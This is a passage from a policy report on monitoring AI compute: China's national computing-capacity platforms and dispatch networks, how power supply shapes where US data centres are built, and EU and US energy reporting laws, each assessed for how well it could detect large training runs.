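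Data can also reach MIIT through a network of "interconnection nodes" for trading computing capacity. Under the government's construction plan, a provider registers with a regional node and gets a unique identifier for its computing resources. The regional node then passes data on the resources, jobs and applications to a national node. By September 2026 the ministry had approved 17 nodes.

In Xiamen, the readings come from the operators' own systems. Each centre encrypts and signs its reports, so the city can confirm who sent a report and that nobody changed it on the way, but it can't tell from the signature whether the operator entered false numbers.

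### Finding customers for idle chips

The government collects this data mainly to find users for underused data centres. More than 100 projects collapsed in 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*, which draws on Reuters reporting from 2025.

The Chinese government plans a national integrated computing network that would let customers rent chips anywhere in the country, much as they buy electricity. The network would send data and computing jobs to centres with spare chips. Zhang Xianghong, who leads a group that writes standards for it, told People's Daily that remote surgery needs priority, while training a large model can wait. By late August 2026, more than 20 companies and other bodies that dispatch computing jobs had joined the National Data Administration's platform.

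One early example is a supercomputing centre in Zhengzhou with tens of thousands of Chinese-made chips. An executive at Sugon, the computer maker involved, told Chinese state media that moving work between centres had raised the network's use from under 50% to full capacity. Sugon has an interest in the project's success, and full use of a network would be remarkable, so the figure may be a peak.

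Mixed hardware makes it difficult to move jobs between centres. Some centres use Nvidia's chips and CUDA software, while others use Huawei's chips and CANN software. Developers have to adapt a job written for one before it will run on the other. In April 2026 CAICT still listed mixed hardware among the industry's main constraints, along with network bottlenecks and poor matching of supply and demand.

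Network delay is less of a problem than it was. Tom's Hardware reports that many western centres missed the 20-millisecond target, but China Mobile's Hubei branch now advertises 10 milliseconds between Wuhan and the eight hubs. Bandwidth matters more for training, because a customer may have to move a huge dataset to the chips. Xinwen Lianbo's *A Rapidly Expanding Computing Network Set to Create Millions of Jobs* (2026) reports that fibre links between east and west are struggling to keep up with the growth in computing.

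In its basic form, the network is a booking system for China's scattered data centres, not a tool for training across multiple sites. Each job runs at whichever centre accepts it, so the network doesn't combine the centres into a single cluster.

### The missing 28%

Officials have published the share of computing capacity outside the National Data Administration's platform but have not broken it down, so any account of it is partly inference. In March 2026 that share was 510,000 petaflops, roughly equivalent to half a million H100s.

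Sites outside the eight hubs account for only part of the capacity missing from the platform. The hubs had more than 80% of the national total, or at least 1.5 million petaflops, while the platform covered 1.37 million, including some sites outside the hubs. It therefore missed at least 130,000 petaflops inside the hubs. One possible reason is that, within the hubs, the platform covers only the designated zones, so it could miss older data centres elsewhere, such as those in central Shanghai or Beijing. The rest of the missing capacity must be outside the hubs, probably in provinces such as Shanxi and Xinjiang.

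The system may miss clusters that companies build for their own use, which would matter more for oversight. The Chinese government's action plan for connecting computing centres sets its 2026 and 2028 targets for "public" computing power, which appears to mean capacity that outside customers can use. In Shanghai, suppliers apply to join the city's monitoring and dispatch platform and promise to report their capacity, but a company that needs all its chips has little reason to apply.

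Such clusters can be large enough to train leading models. The research firm Trivium China (2026) reports that in June 2026 the delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters trained on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. It is unclear whether the platform covers that cluster. Even if every chip were as fast as an H100, the cluster would account for only about a tenth of the computing that was missing in March.

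The remainder might also include military clusters, centres too small to register and new buildings that haven't connected yet. MIIT's ledger could cover some of these sites, since the ministry's January notice applied to major computing companies as well as provinces.

### Telling a busy centre from a training run

A centre that reports 95% use could be training a model, answering users' requests or rendering a film. But CAICT estimates that pre-training a foundation model, the first and largest stage of its training, takes a cluster of about 10,000 chips. With a reliable list of chips, officials could therefore rule out most of the country's data centres as sites for a large training run.

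Xiamen's hourly readings would narrow the list further. If one customer used thousands of GPUs and the links between them at a steady high rate for weeks, training would be a reasonable guess. Inference for the public is more likely to rise and fall with the time of day. But a company could fill quiet hours with other work, and hourly averages don't show the roughly once-a-second rhythm in power use that can reveal training.

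The readings couldn't identify the model. Xiamen's specification has no field for a model's name, its size or the total computing used to train it. Operators choose a contract's purpose from 13 categories, such as transport, health care and finance, none of which is AI training. They can add a description, but the specification doesn't require it to mention a training run. The "task type" in the Guangxi draft would come closer if operators reported it honestly.

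The customer records may be more useful than the readings. They include each company's national registration code, so an official with similar records from every city could add up how much computing capacity one company rents across the country. That could expose a training run split among many small sites, and the official could then ask the company what it was doing. However, there is no public evidence that the national platform receives customer names, and a company could rent through subsidiaries.

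### Dispatching jobs and stopping them

Peng Cheng Laboratory is developing what Xinwen Lianbo calls a "command-and-control center" for large computing tasks. The researcher quoted describes only assigning jobs and running them across the network, and does not say that the government could use the center in Shenzhen to switch off a training run.

A dispatcher decides where a new job goes. It can refuse the job, and it can probably cancel one that it started, but it has no obvious control over work that reached a data centre by another route. A company training a model in its own building doesn't need a dispatcher. Under the Xiamen specification, the data centre sends its report to the city's system, which returns only a confirmation or an error code. The specification includes no command to stop a job.

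The government also hasn't settled who would be in charge. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's dispatch platform, told People's Daily that it was still an open question whether the network needed a single scheduling authority. If one of the more than 20 dispatchers cancelled a customer's job, the customer might book chips through another, unless the dispatchers shared a list of blocked customers.

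In an emergency, the government would more likely order the operator to stop, or have the operator's power cut. The monitoring system would help by showing which sites a company was using and whom to call. For a cluster outside the system, officials would first have to find that information elsewhere.

### Monitoring for efficiency and monitoring for safety

Official descriptions of the two platforms focus on efficiency. MIIT's January notice is meant to improve how resources are allocated, and its five-year plan for the communications industry combines automated monitoring with matching supply and demand, according to the state broadcaster CCTV. Neither these accounts nor the officials quoted by Xinhua and People's Daily connect the platforms with dangerous AI models. A Chinese policy on AI in manufacturing, translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, calls for stronger "safety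 and security governance" but lists the monitoring and scheduling platform under the supply of computing power.

The closest official wording is in the plan for interconnection nodes, which gives each regional node a system for monitoring 运行安全 (operational safety or security, since Chinese uses the same word for both). Local communications regulators build this system and have supervisory duties. It tracks activity in the computing market, but the plan does not mention what a model can do.

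The two purposes also require watching different sites. A dispatcher looks for idle chips, so it has little use for a private cluster that is always full, but that cluster may be the most important one in the country to a safety regulator. A dispatcher can also work well if it sees 72% of the market, while a regulator can't assume that a dangerous run will take place in the part it sees.

China could adapt the system for safety more easily than a country starting from nothing, because it already has a register, reporting channels and officials to run them. It would have to add companies' private clusters, make operators declare large training runs, and collect measurements that operators can't alter. In its notice, MIIT asks for better checks on data quality, but it may only mean checks for mistakes, not for tampering.

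### What a foreign government could learn

Foreign governments presumably see only what China publishes, which is mostly totals. They can use these to tell how fast China is building, but not where a cluster is or what it is being used for.

Even the totals are hard to rely on. Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026), citing Chinese state media, puts Inner Mongolia's capacity at 277,000 petaflops in May 2026, while another state media report from the same month put it at 315,000. The difference equals about 38,000 H100s, almost four times the number of chips in CAICT's example of a pre-training cluster. The two figures may have different cut-off dates. Xinhua listed unclear inventories and slow monitoring among the problems that MIIT's platform was supposed to solve.

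Under an international agreement, China could declare its computing capacity by sharing parts of the monitoring system's records. Inspectors could then compare the entries with satellite images, electricity use and their own chip counts on site. A false entry would be risky for China if inspectors could choose which sites to visit. Inspectors would still need another way to look for clusters that China had left out.

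Without an agreement, the national records would mainly interest foreign intelligence agencies. If the records resemble Xiamen's, an agency that obtained them would have a list of chips, customers and contracts across much of the country. It would have more reason to trust a stolen copy than a published one, because the stolen copy would be the version Chinese officials use themselves. Any false reports from operators would still appear in both.

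## How power supply decides where US clusters are built

Companies in the United States pick sites for large data centres largely by how soon they can get electricity. No federal agency decides where the sites should go, and the country has no counterpart to East Data, West Computing. The five largest sites in Epoch AI's ranking by planned IT power are in Wisconsin, Indiana, New Mexico, Louisiana and Tennessee. Each would have between 1.5 and 2.3 gigawatts (GW) by 2028.

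Companies are in a hurry because delay is expensive. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a mid-2026 study of data centres that build their own power plants, estimates that an AI data centre brings in $10–12 million a year per megawatt. A one-gigawatt site that opens a year late forgoes $10–12 billion. That is about a quarter of the typical cost of a gigawatt of servers and their buildings, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts at $44 billion.

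### From choosing a site to connecting it

A developer first looks for land near a high-voltage line or a gas pipeline, where the utility has spare capacity and local officials will approve the buildings. It then applies for interconnection, the study and approval process for connecting a large user to the grid.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates the interstate grid, but local utilities and regional grid operators handle applications to connect to it. One of these operators, PJM, runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including Virginia, Ohio and Indiana, and its region is one of the busiest for data centres. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) describes the application process there. The developer applies to the company that owns the local transmission lines, usually the utility, which studies the request under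 its own rules. If the utility needs new lines or substations, it presents them to a planning committee for comment. PJM then checks that the additions won't make the wider network less reliable. As of June 2026, PJM's own rules had no study procedure specifically for large users.

Building the lines, substations and power plants that the study shows to be necessary often takes longer than the study itself. PJM expects peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 GW of that. One utility in its region, AES Ohio, expects 6.3 GW of new demand by 2032, which would nearly triple its current peak.

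Waiting times for power vary widely by region. Thomas reports that a new data centre in northern Virginia can wait up to seven years. In central Ohio, the utility AEP Ohio refused all new data-centre agreements from March 2023 to July 2025 while it studied how to serve 30 GW of expected demand. In Texas, many developers now propose opening dates between 2028 and 2030, or later. Construction usually takes less time than these waits. Epoch AI estimates that it takes 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of facility power, based partly on companies' own forecasts.

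The queues also contain many projects that nobody will build. In November 2025, large users had requests for about 226 GW in the queue of ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, up from 63 GW at the end of 2024. According to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*, a company could join by filling in a form. Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* reports that experts suspect large companies of filing many requests and waiting to see which succeeds first. An overseer who used the queue as a list of future clusters would therefore count many of them several times.

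Texas is trying to clean up its list of grid connection requests. A 2025 state law directs regulators to make applicants disclose similar requests they have made elsewhere in the state, with rules due by December 2026. ERCOT is also switching from reviewing requests one at a time to reviewing them in batches. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, charges a $10,000 fee and a study deposit of at least $100,000. Those sums might deter speculators but are trivial for a company planning a site worth billions.

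### Generating power on site

A developer that doesn't want to wait can generate its own electricity behind the meter. The largest and most efficient gas turbines may not arrive until the early 2030s, so developers buy whatever they can get sooner. Thomas found orders for generators on truck trailers, refurbished aircraft engines, fuel cells, and engines from a company that normally supplies cruise ships. GE Vernova says it can install one of its 35 MW trailer-mounted turbines in 14 days.

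Most developers treat on-site power as temporary until they can connect to the grid, then keep the generators as backup. This arrangement suits training better than inference, because a developer can restart a training run from its last saved state after a power failure, while users of a live model would lose the service. Thomas thinks this helps explain why so many of the largest self-powered sites are for customers focused on training. If he is right, the sites with the fewest grid records may also matter most for overseeing training.

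Thomas's firm, Cleanview, has counted these projects twice. It published the first count in the February 2026 edition of *Bypassing the Grid*, and the American Public Power Association reported what share of national plans those projects made up.

| | February 2026 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres planning their own power | 46 | 59 |
| Planned generating capacity | 56 GW | about 90 GW |
| Share of all planned US data-centre capacity | about 30% | more than 25% |

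Planned capacity not powered by the grid grew by about 60% in a few months. Its share of all planned capacity probably fell slightly, which would mean that plans for grid-powered sites grew even faster.

Only about 2 GW of this capacity was operating in mid-2026, three-quarters of it at SpaceXAI's two Colossus sites. Another 1.1 GW was under construction, 32 GW had permits, and the remaining 53 GW was announced or in early planning. Thomas expects about 3 GW to be running by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 GW a year later.

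The energy data company Enverus forecasts that on-site generation will serve 22.5 GW of new US data-centre demand between 2026 and 2030 (Haubert, 2026, *Behind-the-meter generation forecast*). That is only a quarter of the capacity in Cleanview's list, but about 36% of all the data-centre capacity Enverus expects the country to add.

Utah is well above that level. The Kem C. Gardner Policy Institute's *Data Center Growth in Utah and the United States* (2026) reports that about 65% of the capacity under construction there in April 2026 (1,700 of 2,600 MW) was behind the meter or off grid. All 1,700 MW appears to come from two campuses near the town of Delta, Joule's (1,400 MW) and Creekstone's (300 MW). Utah's high share therefore depends mostly on Joule's project, which Thomas found had not signed a tenant and would not have its building shells ready until 2027.

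### Abilene, Memphis and New Carlisle

The three largest operating sites in the country got their power in different ways.

| Site | Power source | Start | IT power, November 2026 | Planned IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Grid and on-site gas | Construction began June 2024 | 824 MW | Not in Epoch AI's top five |
| Colossus 2, Memphis area | Mostly on-site gas, with batteries | Construction began about February 2025 | 946 MW | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
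| New Carlisle, Indiana | Grid | Amazon announced it in April 2024 | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 |

Epoch AI says that about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the three sites is uncertain.

At Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe builds the data centre, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Texas offered plentiful gas from the Permian Basin, an extensive pipeline network and light regulation. Crusoe ordered ten gas turbines in December 2024 and finished installing them in January 2026, which gave the site 360 MW of its own power. According to Epoch AI's records, the first buildings were already running about 130,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025, so their early power probably came at least partly from the grid.

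At full capacity, Abilene would draw roughly a gigawatt, including cooling, by November 2026, about 29 months after construction began. Its ten turbines could supply only about a third of that. Crusoe has ordered 19 more of the same model, which would bring the total to nearly 1 GW, though some may go to other sites. The turbines let OpenAI start large training runs before the full grid connection is ready, and can serve as backup afterwards. Crusoe is also building an expansion at Abilene for Microsoft, which Epoch AI projects will reach 1.5 million H100-equivalents in late 2027. Observers will then have to work out which developer is using which buildings.

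In June 2024 SpaceXAI, then called xAI, brought mobile gas generators to Colossus 1 in Memphis because the local utility would have taken years to supply enough power. The first chips were running by early September, about four months after work on the site began. Thomas calculates that the same project in Virginia would have opened in 2031 if it had waited for the grid.

For Colossus 2, the company put dozens of turbines on the site of an old power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Memphis. By mid-2026 the two Colossus sites had 1,498 MW of gas turbines between them. Large batteries smooth the supply because a training run's power draw can change faster than any gas engine can respond. The state line complicates oversight because anyone who checked only Tennessee's air permits would miss the Southaven turbines.

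Colossus 2 was built quickly, though more slowly than planned. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that it would reach one gigawatt of facility power in February 2026, twelve months after construction began. But in April 2026 it had only about 560,000 H100-equivalents, half its present capacity, and was probably well short of a gigawatt even counting the power used for cooling. It reached a gigawatt some time before November 2026, so it took between 13 and 21 months.

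Amazon's New Carlisle site shows that the grid can sometimes be fast enough. Thomas lists four projects with operating on-site power plants, and none is in New Carlisle, so the site must get its power from the grid. Its supplier is Indiana Michigan Power, a sister company of AEP Ohio. Amazon announced the project while AEP Ohio was still turning data centres away, and being able to get a large connection in Indiana was probably a major attraction. The site was running about 300,000 H100-equivalents by June 2025, 14 months after the announcement, and 690,000 by March 2026.

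### What governments can control

State and local governments have most of the control over where clusters are built. Local officials decide zoning, while states regulate retail electricity sales and the siting of power plants. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. It can change how quickly a site connects to the grid and who pays, but it can't tell a company where to build.

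The federal government has been trying to speed up grid connections. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary asked FERC to consider national rules for users above 20 MW, with some studies finished in as little as 60 days (FERC, *Docket No. RM26-4-000*). FERC responded in June 2026 with separate orders to six regional grid operators. The orders apply to new users of 50 MW or more on high-voltage lines (Wilson and Li, 2026, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*). Each operator had to justify its existing rules or propose better ones, with studies of 60 to 90 days, clearer rules on who pays for upgrades, and terms for sites with their own generators. The orders fell short of what the Trump administration wanted, according to Sorg and Paullin (2026) in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*.

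On October 9 FERC rejected most of a separate PJM plan, under which PJM would have cut power first to large users that did not bring matching new generation (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). FERC found that this intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory. On November 16 the operators filed new proposals. PJM's would study large users and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). The five operators proposed different reforms (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*), so developers will probably still face different rules in each region.

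The orders also leave out much of the country. Texas has its own grid, and Memphis buys its power from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company outside the six regions. Of the three largest sites, only New Carlisle is clearly in an area the orders cover.

The federal government can also influence where clusters are built through permits and land. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, directing agencies to shorten environmental reviews for large data centres and offer them federal land. The order covers projects for AI training, inference, simulation or synthetic data. The Energy Department picked four of its own properties as candidates, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory. Most data centres are on private land and need mainly state and local permits, so the order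 helps them less. On federal land, the government is the landlord and could make inspections or reporting a condition of the lease.

The White House has also asked companies to take responsibility for their own power. Its *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) commits signatories to "build, bring, or buy" enough new generation for their data centres and to pay for the grid upgrades they need. They also agree to pay for power reserved for them even if they don't use it, to hire locally, and to make backup generators available during shortages. POWER Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* lists the seven companies that signed on March 4: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic is not among them, but the list does include Amazon, which owns the New Carlisle site.

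A company can keep this pledge by paying for a new power plant elsewhere on the grid, although people often describe it as a promise to build self-powered data centres. The pledge is also nonbinding (McDermott, *White House’s “BYOG” policy creates opportunities*). Energy market experts quoted in *Trump and AI leaders tout his ‘build your own power plant’ pledge* (Colman, Miller and Long, 2026) doubted that it would protect households from higher bills. Its main effect on oversight may be to encourage on-site generation, since it requires no reports on where the new power goes or what it runs.

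A House committee unanimously passed a bill that would require state regulators to consider standards for charging data centres the full cost of their power, the Missoula Current reported. In the Senate, the proposed DATA Act would exempt power systems that are fully separate from the grid from FERC's jurisdiction, according to Texas RE's *Large Computational Loads* (2026). The exemption would make off-grid sites easier to build and free them from a federal regulator that might otherwise collect information about them.

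Some states compete for data centres by requiring less review. Ohio created a 45-day approval process for on-site power plants in 2025, with no public notice or hearing and no duty to consult local officials. In Wyoming, some developers choose existing industrial parks to avoid an 18-month state review. Utah instead barred local governments in 2026 from offering incentives to data centres of 100 MW or more outside designated development zones. The Chinese province of Gansu uses much the same method.

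States and communities can also block projects. New Mexico stopped a gas pipeline that would have supplied a 2.45 GW power plant for a Stargate site, and the developers later switched to fuel cells. In New Jersey, a data centre that will supply Microsoft has struggled to get an air permit for 400 MW of gas generation. The Kem C. Gardner Policy Institute counts 17 US data centres cancelled and 18 delayed between 2023 and 2025 because of opposition. These decisions were about pollution, water, noise and electricity bills, but they show that a state can delay even a leading AI developer before its chips are running.

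### Who learns of a site

Several agencies usually know about a large cluster before it opens, but each sees only the part it regulates.

| Step | Who learns of it | What they learn | If the site stays off the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | City or county officials | Location, size and layout | Record remains |
| Connection request | Local utility | Location, megawatts and opening date | No request |
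| Grid study | Utility and regional grid operator | Upgrades needed and effect on the network | No study |
| On-site generators | Air-quality regulator | Often the number, model and capacity of turbines | Record remains |
| Operation | Utility, and sometimes the grid operator | Actual electricity use | Usually only the operator and its power supplier |

A site that never connects to the grid does not appear in public grid-planning records, and one that connects later may not appear until years after its chips start running. Without those records, the best evidence of a site's capacity may be its air permit. The company that delivers the site's gas also has records of how much fuel it buys, and an agency with access to them could estimate the site's electricity use.

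Grid operators are starting to collect more data from the sites that do connect. SPP requires large users to report their electricity use in real time. In October 2026 the Energy Department backed continuous tracking of whether PJM's large projects open, shrink or are cancelled, according to *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026). The department wants this so that the right customers pay for new power plants. The same records would give overseers a much better list of future clusters than today's queues. Federal energy surveys could fill some of the remaining gaps, but they are meant for statistics.

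Confidentiality agreements make it harder to combine what each agency knows. Developers often ask utilities and local officials to sign them during negotiations over land, power and tax breaks, and may also use a code name or an unfamiliar subsidiary. The agreements commonly keep the customer's name and the terms of its power contract secret, though they can't keep the building secret for long. A regulator with legal authority can generally still demand the information, so the agreements are a bigger obstacle for residents and independent researchers.

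Commercial secrecy can continue after a site opens. The Kem C. Gardner Policy Institute left eight of Utah's 48 operating data centres off its public list to avoid disclosing them, and could not find the capacity of two Oracle sites that it did name. Epoch AI projected that a site at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would have almost a million H100-equivalents by mid-November 2026, but it lists neither an owner nor a user for the chips.

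Even specialists can miss large projects. The institute's original commercial data source showed only 0.1 GW of planned data centres in Utah, but the institute found 2.6 GW by searching permits, company websites and news reports. Some of the difference may be new projects, since the commercial data were several months older. US senators apparently found a private tracker more useful than any government list. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that the Senate asked Thomas for a briefing on self-powered data centres, then opened an investigation into many of the companies he had identified.

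None of these steps requires a developer to declare a training run. A zoning board needs to know about buildings and noise, a utility about megawatts, and an air regulator about emissions. Texas comes closest to asking about the computing work. Applicants there fill in a form from ERCOT (2025), on which they choose a type of load from a menu and describe it in detail, including any new technology. Engineers use the answers to simulate how the site will affect the grid, and an applicant could describe its pattern of electricity use without naming an AI model.

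Grid operators have their own reason to ask about training. ESIG (2026), a summary from a group of power-system engineers, warns that the changing power demand of AI training and inference creates new risks for the grid. An operator worried about sudden swings in demand could reasonably ask what kind of work a site will do and how its power draw will vary. The answer would describe the developer's plans at the time of the application, and the developer could later use the chips differently.

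## Energy reporting laws in the European Union and the United States

A government can get a list of its clusters by ordering reports on the electricity use of every data centre above a certain size, instead of piecing the list together from permits and grid studies in different offices. It can order these reports from the operators, who know most about their own sites, or from the utilities, which already meter their customers and have less reason to hide anything. The European Union asks operators, while the United States has so far relied mostly on estimates but is preparing to ask both operators and utilities.

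The EU and the United States designed their energy reporting rules to help them plan for rising electricity demand, not for AI safety. The EU also wants data centres to waste less energy and water.

### The European database

The EU scheme is based on Article 12 of the 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, with detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024). The rules apply to data centres whose IT equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kW, according to the law firm CMS's *Specification of the European publication obligations for data centres*. That is enough power for about 385 H100s, and one-twentieth of the 10 MW at which satellite detection becomes reliable. The rules cover companies that run a site for their own use and those that rent space or machines to others.

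Each operator reports the site's name, location, type, owner and operator to a European database or through a national system. The operator also reports the site's total energy use, the part used by IT equipment, and the site's renewable energy, water and waste heat, according to the Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators.

The first reports, covering 2023, were due on 15 September 2024, and the second on 15 May 2025. The industry association EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive* explains that operators had to file the first report even if their country had not yet written the directive into national law. But operators could leave out figures they had no system to collect in 2023. They did not have to describe their IT equipment until 2025, and then only machines installed after 6 June 2024. The database could therefore include an older cluster's electricity use but no description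 of its chips.

The Commission and national governments must keep reports on individual sites confidential. Inside Energy & Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024) notes that the Commission may publish the data only as totals for each country and for the whole EU. An EU study, *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability*, breaks down its sample of reporting data centres by country. A government can't tell from the number of reports alone how many operators broke the rule. It would also need to know how many sites should have reported, and would have to get that number from another source, such as building permits or grid connections.

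The European Commission (2026) drafted a second regulation that would use the reports to rate data centres. The database would issue an electronic label for each one. If the labels are public, outsiders could learn about individual sites, but only about their environmental performance. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology trade association, called performance standards premature and asked for changes to the reporting rules. A proposal to add questions about AI would probably meet similar resistance.

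### The cryptocurrency survey of 2024

The US government's powers to collect energy data date from the shortages of the 1970s. Congress first created an agency to gather information from companies that produce or consume energy, according to *Information is Power* (2026), a report by the AI policy advocacy group ARI. In 1976 Congress set up the office that became the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistics agency.

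The EIA tried to use these powers on cryptocurrency miners, which run data centres of specialised chips to earn bitcoin. On January 24, 2024, it asked the Office of Management and Budget, which approves federal forms, for emergency permission to survey them (Baker McKenzie, *To End a Lawsuit Department of Energy Agrees to Halt Its Survey*, 2024). The survey was compulsory and covered 82 companies (Rowe, *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey*, 2024). Answers were due on the last Friday of each month, starting on February 23. The emergency approval would have expired on July 31, according to the settlement that ended the survey, which is reproduced in Orrick's *Energy Department discontinues crypto mining survey following settlement* (2024).

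Federal law normally requires an agency to consult the public before it imposes a new form, but the agency can skip this step if the delay would cause public harm. On February 22 the mining company Riot Platforms and a trade group, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued. They argued that the EIA had not shown any such harm, according to *Texas Blockchain Council, et al. v. Department of Energy, et al.*, a summary by their lawyers at NCLA. They also called the survey invasive.

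Fortune (2024) reports that the plaintiffs soon won a 14-day delay. The government settled on March 1. An EIA spokesperson told Blockworks that the agency had withdrawn the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received (*EIA to drop emergency bitcoin miner survey following court battle*).

The case was settled, so no court decided whether the EIA may demand such data from a data centre. The plaintiffs' main legal argument was about the skipped consultation. On February 9, two weeks before the lawsuit, the agency had begun an ordinary consultation on a three-year version of the survey, and it could have waited for that to finish.

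### The US surveys of 2026

The EIA has moved more slowly on data centres. In March 2026 it launched voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state, and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies with data centres in these areas and asked each to report on at least one site (EIA, 2026), so a company with several sites could choose which to report on.

The agency's administrator, Tristan Abbey, listed the questions in an April letter (EIA, 2026) to Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had urged a mandatory annual survey. They cover annual electricity use, on-site generation, cooling, the building's type, age and floor area, and measures of its servers. No company had to answer every question. Abbey planned to run a second round in at least three more states, finish both rounds by September 30, and then conduct a mandatory national survey.

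On November 27 the EIA proposed that national survey, Form EIA-872. It would go to every data centre with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW, enough for about 770 H100s. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects 1,400 responses a year, each taking a little under nine hours to prepare. The agency would publish only totals. The notice doesn't specify whether answers will be compulsory, despite Abbey's stated plan. The public can comment until January 26, 2027, and the first survey, covering 2026, would follow later that year.

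Utilities will also have to report. President Trump signed a broad economic law on December 3, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). The law directs the EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, an annual survey of the power industry, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The same report describes a FERC-approved rule requiring utilities, including in PJM's region, to enter users of 50 MW or more in a register of large loads.

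In November 2025, Representative Stephen Cohen introduced a bill that would go much further. It would make operators and their utilities report every data centre and cryptocurrency mine above 100 kW, according to congress.wiki (2025). The bill has made no progress since it was introduced.

| Scheme | Size limit | H100s at the limit | Who reports | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | 500 kW of IT power | About 385 | Operator | In force |
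| Form EIA-872 | 1 MW of IT power | About 770 | Operator | Proposed for 2027 |
| US large-load register | 50 MW | Roughly 30,000, allowing for cooling | Utility | Approved |
| Cohen's bill | 100 kW of IT power | About 77 | Operator and utility | No progress |

### What an energy total reveals

A steady load of 10 MW uses 87.6 million kilowatt-hours a year, or about 7.3 million a month. Roughly 9,000 American homes use that much, so it stands out on a single customer's bill. But aluminium smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night, so a utility that knew only the total couldn't tell them from an AI cluster.

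A reporting law removes some of this confusion because operators must identify their sites as data centres. The EIA surveys manufacturers on a separate form, described in its *Agency Information Collection Extension with changes*, so a smelter whose operator reports honestly would be on another list. Cryptocurrency mines are harder to separate. Kearney, a Reuters journalist, calls them a different type of data centre, and they could well fit the EIA's definition of a data centre as a building, or part of one, that mainly houses servers.

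Even for a known data centre, total electricity use doesn't show how much AI computing the site can do, because some chips do far more work per watt than others. A building of ordinary web servers could use as much electricity and have no AI chips.

Annual totals also don't show when a site was busy. A cluster that ran at full power for three months and at 40% for the other nine would report the same total as one that ran at 55% all year. Monthly figures would show the difference, but a busy quarter could be due to a training run, a new customer or a rush of users. Neither annual nor monthly figures would show the once-a-second rise and fall in power use during training.

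Annual energy totals are more useful for ruling out training. A run on 100,000 H100s uses about 3.1 million kilowatt-hours a day before cooling, so a site that used 10 million in a year could not have hosted that run for much more than three days. If the total is accurate, an overseer can rule out the site without inspecting it.

### Scattered sites and self-generated power

Multi-site training weakens that test. If the developer split the same run among 20 sites of 5,000 H100s, each site would use about 156,000 kilowatt-hours a day. A site with an annual total of 10 million kilowatt-hours could have hosted its share of the run for about 64 days.

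A low size limit still puts all 20 sites on the list, because each has about 6.5 MW of IT power, but the 50 MW register would contain none of them. The developer would need more than 260 sites to keep each one below the EU's limit, or more than 130 to keep each below the proposed US limit. Finding, connecting and staffing that many buildings would be expensive and hard to hide.

However, listing the sites would not show that they serve the same AI developer. The EU database records owners and operators, so a developer that rented space from 20 companies might not be named in it at all. Customer records like those in Xiamen would make the link much easier to find.

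Rules that depend on utility bills miss behind-the-meter power. The utility's figure for a site like Colossus 2 would be far too low, and a site with no grid connection would have no utility bill.

Operator reports can close this gap. The EU asks for a site's total energy use, whatever the source, and the EIA asked about on-site generation in its pilots. The EIA's annual survey of existing and planned power plants, Form EIA-860 (EIA, 2025), could also help it find generators built for data centres. An agency with both sets of records could add the utility's figure to a site's own generation and compare the sum with what the operator reported, and a large mismatch would be a reason to ask questions.

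### What AI oversight would require

To use either scheme, an AI regulator would need to know the number and model of AI chips at each site and who uses them. Operators or developers would also have to declare any training run above a compute threshold. The regulator could then check these declarations against the energy figures, because a run that would need far more electricity than a site reported using could not have taken place there as described.

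The reports would also have to arrive sooner. The EU's May 2025 reports covered 2024, so a training run that began in January 2024 might first appear in a report 16 months later, probably after it had finished. A new cluster can start running within months, as Colossus 1 did. An annual survey can confirm that such a cluster exists, but a regulator who wanted to intervene would need notice before it started and at least monthly updates afterwards.

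Someone would then have to check what operators report. A false energy report could be a mistake or an attempt to hide a cluster, and neither scheme was designed to catch an operator determined to lie. Spot inspections, meters outside the operator's control, and the comparison with utility records would help.

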